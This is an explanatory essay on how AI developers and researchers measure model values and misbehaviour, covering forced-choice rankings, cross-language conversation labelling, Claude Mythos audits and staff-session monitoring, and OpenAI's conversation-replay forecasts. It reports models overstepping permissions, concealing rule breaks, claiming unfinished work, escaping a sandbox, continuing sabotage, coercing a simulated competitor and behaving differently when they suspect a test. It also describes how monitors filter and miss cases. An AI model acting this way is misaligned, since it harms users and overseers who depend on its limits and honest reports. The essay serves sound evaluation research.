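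The researchers put such questions to twelve models from four developers and scored how far each answer favoured a value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 questions, and on more than 70,000 questions some models favoured a value that others opposed. On the questions that divided them most, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models tended to prioritise efficiency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional depth. Claude models also refused up to seven times as often as the others.

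Some of these differences may reflect muddled instructions. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, and all five broke it 5 to 13 times as often on the divisive questions. Under the spec, models should assume good intentions and avoid enabling harm, for example, but they can't always do both when a possible researcher makes a risky request. The models seemed to settle such conflicts more or less arbitrarily, so their answers in these cases are weak evidence of stable priorities.

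A ranking of values should predict what a model does next, and a researcher who writes as Tim tested this in an interim note. From 43,960 of the questions, he gave every value a strength for each model, so that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

For example, GPT-4.1-mini's strength was 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint". The gap of 1.73 means that drama should win about 85% of the time. For Grok-4 the gap was 7.10, which makes drama almost certain to win. (The full calculation also allows for questions whose wording favours one side.)

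On questions left out of the calculation, the rankings correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Tim then used Petri, the automated audit, to hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. The rankings again did better than chance within each model, but they predicted differences between models only for some pairs. This test used just twenty pairs of values and was fairly easy, because the pairs were chosen where the rankings predicted clear preferences and large disagreements. He concluded that the measure is "not super consistent".

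The method assumes that a model's preference between two values is the same in every context. If the preference varies, a single ranking averages the differences. *Values in the Wild* gives good reason to doubt the assumption. Claude was unusually likely both to resist and to strongly support "creative freedom" when users expressed it, presumably because some users wanted violent content and others wanted a more fulfilling career.

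In his last experiment, Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. Overall, this didn't make models any less likely to refuse. If refusals follow something like fixed rules, as he suggests, they may be a poor guide to the priorities behind a model's other answers. The experiment used only a small set of questions, so it can't settle this.

Forced choices remain popular because they are cheap to run and work on any model, including unreleased ones. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses thousands of them to rank people, companies and countries by how much recent models favour them. Forced choices don't measure how often models express these preferences in everyday use, since few users ask a model to choose between two countries.

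### Four axes, three models and twenty languages

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison of real conversations, *Claude’s values across models and languages*. It covers 309,815 conversations, again with ordinary users and subjective tasks. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

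The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together. For example, answers labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". They used a statistical procedure to turn these patterns into four axes, each running between two groups of values.

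| Axis | Some of the values at each end | Languages in which Claude leaned each way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodation / harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth–rigour | encouragement / accuracy | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | critical thinking / compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour–execution | intellectual honesty / results | Dutch / Indonesian |

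Values at opposite ends of a scale can appear together. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation.

People use different models, and different languages, for different things. The researchers therefore subtracted the differences that each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed could explain. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also makes the axes a poor tool for studying sycophancy. If Claude grew warmer whenever users expressed warmth, this subtraction would remove much of that effect.

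The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remained. Two conversations could therefore score the same on all four and still differ in most of the values Claude expressed, such as whether it brought up historical accuracy or patient autonomy. Some of the other 85% must be noise from the labelling. Still, 15% is much more than the roughly 1.2% (4 ÷ 339) that any four axes would have captured if the 339 values had varied equally and independently.

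The models differed in the ways their users might expect. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer, joked more and affirmed people's ideas, while Opus 4.6 got straight to the point. Opus 4.7 challenged false assumptions, criticised users' work candidly and warned of risks unprompted. But the average differences were small. On the deference–caution axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. These averages imply that the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

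The widest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, is 0.38 standard deviations. If conversations follow a bell curve along the axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If we compared each model's average over 100 independent conversations, Opus 4.7's would be more cautious over 99% of the time. Someone who works with both models every day could therefore notice a difference that would be almost invisible in a single chat.

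Language made the most difference on the warmth–rigour and candour–execution axes. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality. This could be because the training data is uneven or because Claude follows each language's norms of politeness, and the company doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. The controls also can't remove every difference between people who write in Hindi and people who write in Russian. A cleaner test would be to translate one weak business plan into all 20 languages and ask Claude for its opinion, which would also show whether the warmer answers obscure the plan's faults.

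### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude models did the labelling in both of Anthropic's studies and most of the scoring in the forced-choice study by Zhang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be helpful may be predisposed to find helpfulness. But Claude may also be better than other models at recognising the principles behind its own answers.

If the labeller is biased towards finding helpfulness, this most weakens claims about Claude as a whole, such as the finding that it is broadly "prosocial". The bias matters less when researchers compare models, because it would inflate every model's score. It matters more when they compare languages, since the labeller might mistake ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out some remaining bias.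 The Decoder also notes that the model profiles match descriptions Anthropic had already given, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Outside researchers are beginning to measure Claude's values. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as requests for advice, and compared its answers with those of people in 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of people in Northern Europe and the English-speaking world. The survey makes it possible to compare Claude with people, but its questions don't come from Claude's users.

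Anthropic has also let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put their own questions to samples of real conversations. Anthropic could object to their findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. The groups still had to use Anthropic's tool, so their measurements were less independent than their questions.

Another developer's model and people who hadn't seen Claude's labels could label the same conversations. For some values, those people would need to be experts. An answer can stress historical accuracy and still get the causes of a war wrong, and a general reviewer might accept the "historical accuracy" label without noticing the error.

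## Claude Mythos Preview in audits and in use by staff

Audit scores and labels from everyday chats are hard to compare because they usually describe different models doing different things. Claude Mythos Preview allows a closer comparison because Anthropic audited it and had its own staff work with it in the same few weeks of early 2026, then published both sets of results. Anthropic never released the model to the public because its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws could have helped attackers. It limited outside access to selected partners, who could use the model to defend important software.

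Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy staff use of Claude Mythos Preview in research, model training and security. This was mostly cooperative expert use, since the staff wanted the work to succeed and could usually judge it, though they sometimes left the model to work alone for long stretches.

### From the first review to the system card

The system card that Anthropic published in April gives the order of events.

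| When (2026) | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | reviewed the first usable version for 24 hours | no sign of consistent hidden goals, so staff could start using it |
| From 24 February | let staff use early versions and monitored their sessions | a few dozen significant incidents |
| In the following weeks | adjusted the training several times with these incidents in mind | no more incidents of the most severe kinds in the final version |
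| By 7 April | audited the final version and published the system card | better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure |

The 24-hour review was new. Staff could start using versions of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good. This time, a small team first ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including an automated audit and attacks by security specialists. The model refused to help steal its own weights (the numbers that make it up), even under pressure. But it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't and knowingly submitted wrong proofs, much as Claude Opus 4.5 had done with Schwartz.

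### How the audit works

Anthropic's internal audit works like Petri but on a larger scale, with an investigator model in the auditor's role. For Mythos Preview, it started from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. The scenarios included a user trying to commit fraud and a routine task with a chance to cut corners. Two different investigators each ran every scenario, for a total of about 2,300 sessions, and a single session could contain dozens of conversations. The judge scored each session out of 10 on several dozen behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and reckless use of tools.

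Anthropic then compares each model's average scores with those of other models. The averages mean little alone, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. They can also hide rare but severe behavior. Suppose one model scores 9 for recklessness in ten of 2,300 sessions and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.03. A model that scores a harmless 2 in a hundred sessions and 1 in the rest averages 1.04, so it looks slightly worse.

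One investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with weaker safeguards. The other was Mythos Preview itself, which built more realistic scenarios and drew out more surprising behaviour. A model that investigates and judges itself might be too lenient, but Mythos Preview did not score significantly better than an earlier model with one investigator and significantly worse with the other on any measure.

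The final version did very well in the audit. Compared with Opus 4.6, cooperation with misuse and deception-related behaviour both fell by more than half, and reckless tool use also declined. An earlier version also did well on the public Petri tests, with judges from three developers.

### What staff use brought to light

The incidents mostly began with ordinary requests. A researcher asked an early version to stop one test that was no longer useful, and it stopped everyone's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version put internal technical material on a public page, which the user hadn't wanted. When a missing permission blocked a task, early versions sometimes looked for a way around it. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, they appeared to recognise that they had broken a rule and tried to conceal it.

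In these cases the model put finishing the user's task ahead of the limits on how to do it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal, so its behaviour resembles Claude faking a plot in Schwartz's project, though here the model could also damage other people's work.

All the most severe incidents involved early versions. Anthropic says it didn't know how risky those versions were when it gave them to staff, and that the most concerning behaviour "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". The review and the audits of the early versions had missed this behaviour. Anthropic then retrained the model, so the good audit of the final version doesn't contradict what staff saw earlier. For the final version, the audit and staff's experience largely agree. Staff's clearest complaint was that it kept going when it should have waited for a person, which is a milder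 form of the same priority. But staff had used all the versions for only six weeks in total, so a rarer problem could still have gone unnoticed.

### How Anthropic monitors its staff's sessions

Nobody could read all these sessions, so Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor them afterwards. One monitor reads the model's reasoning and answers. A second monitor, run on a sample of the model's actions, also reads the requests and earlier steps. Another stage discards about 95% of the second monitor's flags, and a researcher sees roughly 30 summaries a week from the rest.

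The filtering is needed because real problems are rare. The second monitor flags about 1% of normal traffic. If one item in 10,000 is a real problem, at least 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Filtering also removes some real cases, and the monitor itself missed two of seven known examples of reckless or risky behaviour. Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored answers, but that counts only the attempts Anthropic's system detected. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found one strategy that evaded it almost every time.

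The monitors found several cases of dishonesty that nobody else had noticed, even though the model's users were experts. But they did not alert a researcher to two accidental mass deletions of computing jobs. The first stage of monitoring had flagged both, and Anthropic thinks the later stage dropped them because it focused on more dangerous behaviour. Red teams that choose in advance which harms to look for can miss other behaviour in the same way.

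### Why the early tests missed it

Length was one reason. An investigator has to invent every file and error message, and it struggles to keep this up convincingly through a very long session. Rarity was another. Suppose a kind of incident happens in one ordinary session in 10,000. The chance that 2,300 such sessions include at least one is

1 − 0.9999^2,300 ≈ 21%

An audit is more likely to catch a model getting around restrictions if it tests situations that provoke this behaviour, but the investigator has to know which situations those are. The model tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed or when a fault had broken its tools. In a simulation, a tool is broken only if the investigator thinks to break it. The security specialists asked the model to do something plainly wrong and it refused, but they might have learned more by giving it a legitimate job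 with a faulty tool.

The review had included a replay of a week of staff's coding requests, so real requests weren't enough on their own. Anthropic also blames the small number of testers, who couldn't match the variety of work that staff later brought to the model. It also blames the 24-hour limit, which encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The model had given an early hint during training, when it occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that made a task easier, but Anthropic couldn't tell how such habits would carry over to real work.

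The tests were probably right that Mythos Preview was less inclined to misbehave than Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this for every version it used, and attributes the extra risk mainly to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they made possible. A simple formula shows how both can be true:

expected damage = number of tasks × share that go wrong × damage each time

If a new model fails half as often, but staff give it three times as many tasks and each failure does twice the damage, the expected damage triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). An audit mainly estimates how often the model fails. Staff use also showed how much work people would hand over to the model and what happened when it failed.

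### What staff use could not have shown

In one test described in the system card, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox, a computer sealed off from other systems, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its success on obscure public websites without being asked. Staff would have had little reason to ask for a sandbox escape during normal work.

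They would also have had no reason to ask for help with drug synthesis or political deception, so their sessions can't show how the model responds to such requests. The audit did get some harmful answers to them, though generally only after long, careful effort.

Outside testers showed Mythos Preview a record in which it had apparently already begun to undermine AI safety research, then let it continue. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. In the testers' other scenarios, Opus 4.6 never began such sabotage by itself, and Anthropic reports no instance of Mythos Preview doing so. The result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure everyday risk because the situation tested is unusual and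 might never arise naturally.

Andon Labs, a testing company, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview compete in a simulated vending-machine business where only the most profitable agent would survive. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did nothing comparable. The test shows how the model behaved when told to maximise profit, an instruction few of Anthropic's researchers would give it.

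Tests also let researchers give several models the same task, whereas staff change what they ask for as models improve. Their disadvantage is evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of the main audit's transcripts, found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the activity related to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with misuse. Real work avoids this problem, but Anthropic acknowledges that such work is less varied and less adversarial than tests.

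Some failures could escape both methods. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws in code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit didn't catch this. Anthropic says its staff's current use wouldn't have triggered the behaviour either, although its monitors could recognise it once it occurred.

Nearly all the evidence from staff use concerns agents doing technical work, so it supports testing models in real use more than any claim about how they behave in conversation. It doesn't show whether Mythos Preview flatters a novelist or steers a columnist. Even for technical work, the clearest example of deference came from a test. The model sometimes followed a user's mistaken theory of a fault despite having seen evidence against it. In one case, it kept waiting for a file after seeing that the settings contained the wrong filename.

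### Turning staff sessions into tests

Anthropic then used some of the staff's experience in the audit. Investigators could give the tested model real tools on isolated computers, copies of the company's code, and the start of a real staff session. Some scenarios continued sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly.

This makes the audit more realistic, but it has the same bias as Anthropic's stress test of relationship advice. A new model that is just as reckless, but in different situations, will look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges the bias but doesn't think it changed the results much.

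For Mythos 5, the successor released in June, Anthropic added 86 scenarios built from real sessions. A screening system chose sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work, whether or not an earlier model had failed in them. This should reduce the bias, but the screeners still had to decide in advance what counted as an opportunity.

### Whether later models repeat the pattern

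In monitored use, Mythos 5 got around restrictions to finish users' tasks about as often as Mythos Preview; both did so in fewer than 0.01% of monitored answers. Mythos 5 sometimes interpreted permissions too broadly, and in rare cases it invented a user's approval. This time the tests before release were consistent with this, showing somewhat more reckless or destructive behaviour than in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that nothing in the reports from staff and outside pilot users seriously contradicted its tests.

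More serious evidence about Mythos 5 came from a targeted test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The test therefore combined a demanding task with access to the real internet, a combination found in neither simulated audits nor ordinary office work.

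A test like this helps only if someone checks what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models reached real systems because testers had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and the fourth in a set that search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described it. Staff using Mythos Preview had seen warning signs of this months before.

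Monitoring of Mythos 5.1, released in September, again found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored answers. Anthropic says outside evaluators caught the recent incidents and its internal evaluations did not. One partner saw the model read files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had used the same flaw.

The audit became harder to interpret with Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model more careful, a good audit score would overstate how carefully the model works for staff on real tasks.

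## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

Anthropic built its more realistic audit scenarios from staff sessions it had selected for the purpose, so the scenarios can't show how often a problem would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that frequency by replaying a random sample of real conversations through an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on OpenAI's own models. Most of their data come from ordinary ChatGPT users, and they don't distinguish experts from other users.

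### How the replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave.

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, as a prefix, and discards the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
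4. A grader checks every answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks GPT-5.4's answers to real users, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

Because the first step samples individual messages, a conversation with sixty user messages is sixty times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. Long sessions therefore have more weight here than in studies that sample whole conversations.

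The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool.

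The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, weeks after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind.

### Comparison with adversarially selected prompts

OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses it in system cards and launch decisions, but it covers only disallowed content. Over three launches, the real rate of a disallowed category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

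The table shows four of the 13. Rates are per 100,000 answers, and the last column gives the share of Challenging Prompts on which each model failed.

| Category and launch | Real rate | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
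| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

In the second row, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 on the hard prompts but less often in everyday use, so the hostile test ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The 92% and 54% make the gap look wider than it is. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Counting a tie as a miss is fair because the real rate did change, but a tie is less misleading than a prediction in the wrong direction. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

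The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts results into forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates. The replay did better than those forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

So the replay is probably the better guide to changes in everyday misbehaviour. We can't infer much from this about the value of live red-teaming, because Challenging Prompts are a fixed collection of old failures, while red-teamers can change their approach when an attempt fails.

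### Where the forecasts failed

A much simpler forecast proved harder to beat. The researchers had predicted that the replay would do better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all of them was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives five of the categories, again per 100,000 answers, where

error factor = larger of forecast and real rate ÷ smaller of the two

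| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Replay's error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a small fall in answers that encourage emotional dependence on ChatGPT, but these became two and a half times as common. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low, whereas using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would have been about three times too low.

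Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favors a forecast of no change. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer than that forecast in 8 of 11 categories. Where it changed less, the replay was closer in only 3 of 9. This split is weaker evidence for the replay than it looks, because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than 1.5 in the second. A developer also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into. The better argument for the replay is that it can warn developers of a change, while a forecast of no change never can.

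Most of the largest errors seem fixable. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The resulting rates should have matched the real ones, but some didn't, which points to a fault in the replay rather than a change in what users asked. OpenAI had generated the answers through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and has since corrected this. It calculates that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly realistic system. The median error across all the launches was already a modest 1.5-fold.

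The audit for unlisted problems has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of replayed conversations showed that the method would have found it before release. With GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. A problem affecting 2.9 in 100,000 answers should have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and the researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything appearing at least 10 times. That assumption is reasonable for a problem like pretending to search the web, but more doubtful for undeserved praise, which an auditor might see hundreds of times without recognising it.

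Replaying conversations can't reliably catch very rare failures. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages and still relies on red-teaming for rarer dangers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

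### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because real people wrote the user messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about who might be checking its work.

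| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

The model could often recognize the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

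The comparison favors the replay in two ways. It left out Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations and may look just as natural. Also, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model has to continue an older model's conversations. It might become suspicious if it noticed that the earlier answers didn't sound like its own.

Other evidence suggests that models are good at spotting tests in general. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, even the four open-source models would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time. Evaluation awareness shaped Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to cheema. But some tests pass for real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another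 developer, found that its model mentioned being tested about as often in tests as in real use, except in jailbreak tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its score a lot in opposite directions. A model can therefore look worse in a test than it is if it wrongly guesses what the testers want.

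Newer models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed Fable 5.1's (57% to 53%). The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's.

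### Public chats that rank models as Petri does

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which ordinary users agreed to make public in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

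*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two more models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is close enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. The forecasts were far worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which rarely appear in these old chats.

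They then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything it considered misaligned, without a list of what to look for. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, and the two methods ranked them almost identically:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (11 × 120) = 0.973

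A perfect match between the two rankings would give 1. Eight of the eleven models had the same place in both rankings, two were one place apart, and one was two places apart.

The similar rankings are some evidence against the idea that friendly use reveals something adversarial testing misses. Petri stages deception, sabotage and requests for dangerous help, while WildChat users mostly want help with an email or some code. If the two kinds of conversation brought out very different values, the rankings should have differed more.

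Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement and don't choose between them. One is that ordinary chats reveal a broad tendency towards safety that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score depends largely on everyday failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, so both methods measure general quality. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

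Release dates might also account for some of the agreement. Both methods show models improving over time, and two measures that improve with each generation will rank models similarly even if they have little else in common. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a tougher test. A smaller worry, which Sheahan and Carroll admit, is that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but OpenAI made that one too.

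Even a perfect match would concern only how the models rank. Two models could each misbehave in 2% of answers and get the same single score, even if one overpraised drafts and the other explained how to make poison. A novelist choosing between them would need to know how each one misbehaves.

The result weakens the general claim that friendly conversations and adversarial audits give different pictures of a model. It has much less bearing on long collaboration with experts, because both methods sampled almost none of it. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

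### Whose conversations are missing

OpenAI's private sample is much more recent than WildChat, but it also leaves out a lot of expert work. The historian's conversations about her box of letters aren't in the sample if she uses ChatGPT through an employer's Enterprise account, attaches scans of the letters, uses a Temporary Chat, or has told OpenAI not to use her data to improve its models. A scientist who reaches the model through his own program is also excluded, because the study omits API traffic. An expert who pastes text into a personal account can still be included, but nobody has reported how many such people there are.

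The replay also stops after one new answer. If the sampled message is the historian's sixtieth, the preceding 59 answers all come from the old model. If the old model was blunt with her, a new model inclined to flatter may imitate the bluntness in the prefix and pass, even though it would have been praising her by the tenth answer if it had handled the whole conversation. Anthropic's stress test on relationship advice had the opposite problem, since its prefixes were already sycophantic.

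Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. That is some evidence that one answer is enough to forecast the 20 behaviours they track. It doesn't show that one answer is enough to forecast value drift in the model, which by definition develops over more than one answer.

None of those 20 categories covers general sycophancy, so a model that called the historian's thin third chapter superb would pass on all of them. Williams and colleagues do track two of the more dangerous related behaviors, reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional reliance. They also track "misrepresenting work completion," where a model claims to have finished a task when it hasn't, which would include some of the dishonesty Schwartz encountered while supervising Claude.

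OpenAI could easily add the category. It had a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in 2025, and it says that replays can estimate any property of a model's answers. Grading would be difficult, because the grader would have to detect that the chapter is thin.

A separate experiment came much closer to cooperative expert use. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Such sessions are hard to replay because an agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

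They had another model invent the results of the commands. To make these realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a separate model the real and simulated endings of each session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

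When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the original ones, and GPT-5.5 did worse in most categories. So replays can be used for skilled technical work, at least by a developer that has the files. The historian's letters might be simpler to replay, since reading a scan doesn't change it.

### Searching for conversations that turn sour

One way to extend the list of failures that a replay counts is to look for unhappy users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, work out whether ChatGPT had caused it, and group what they found into common themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec.

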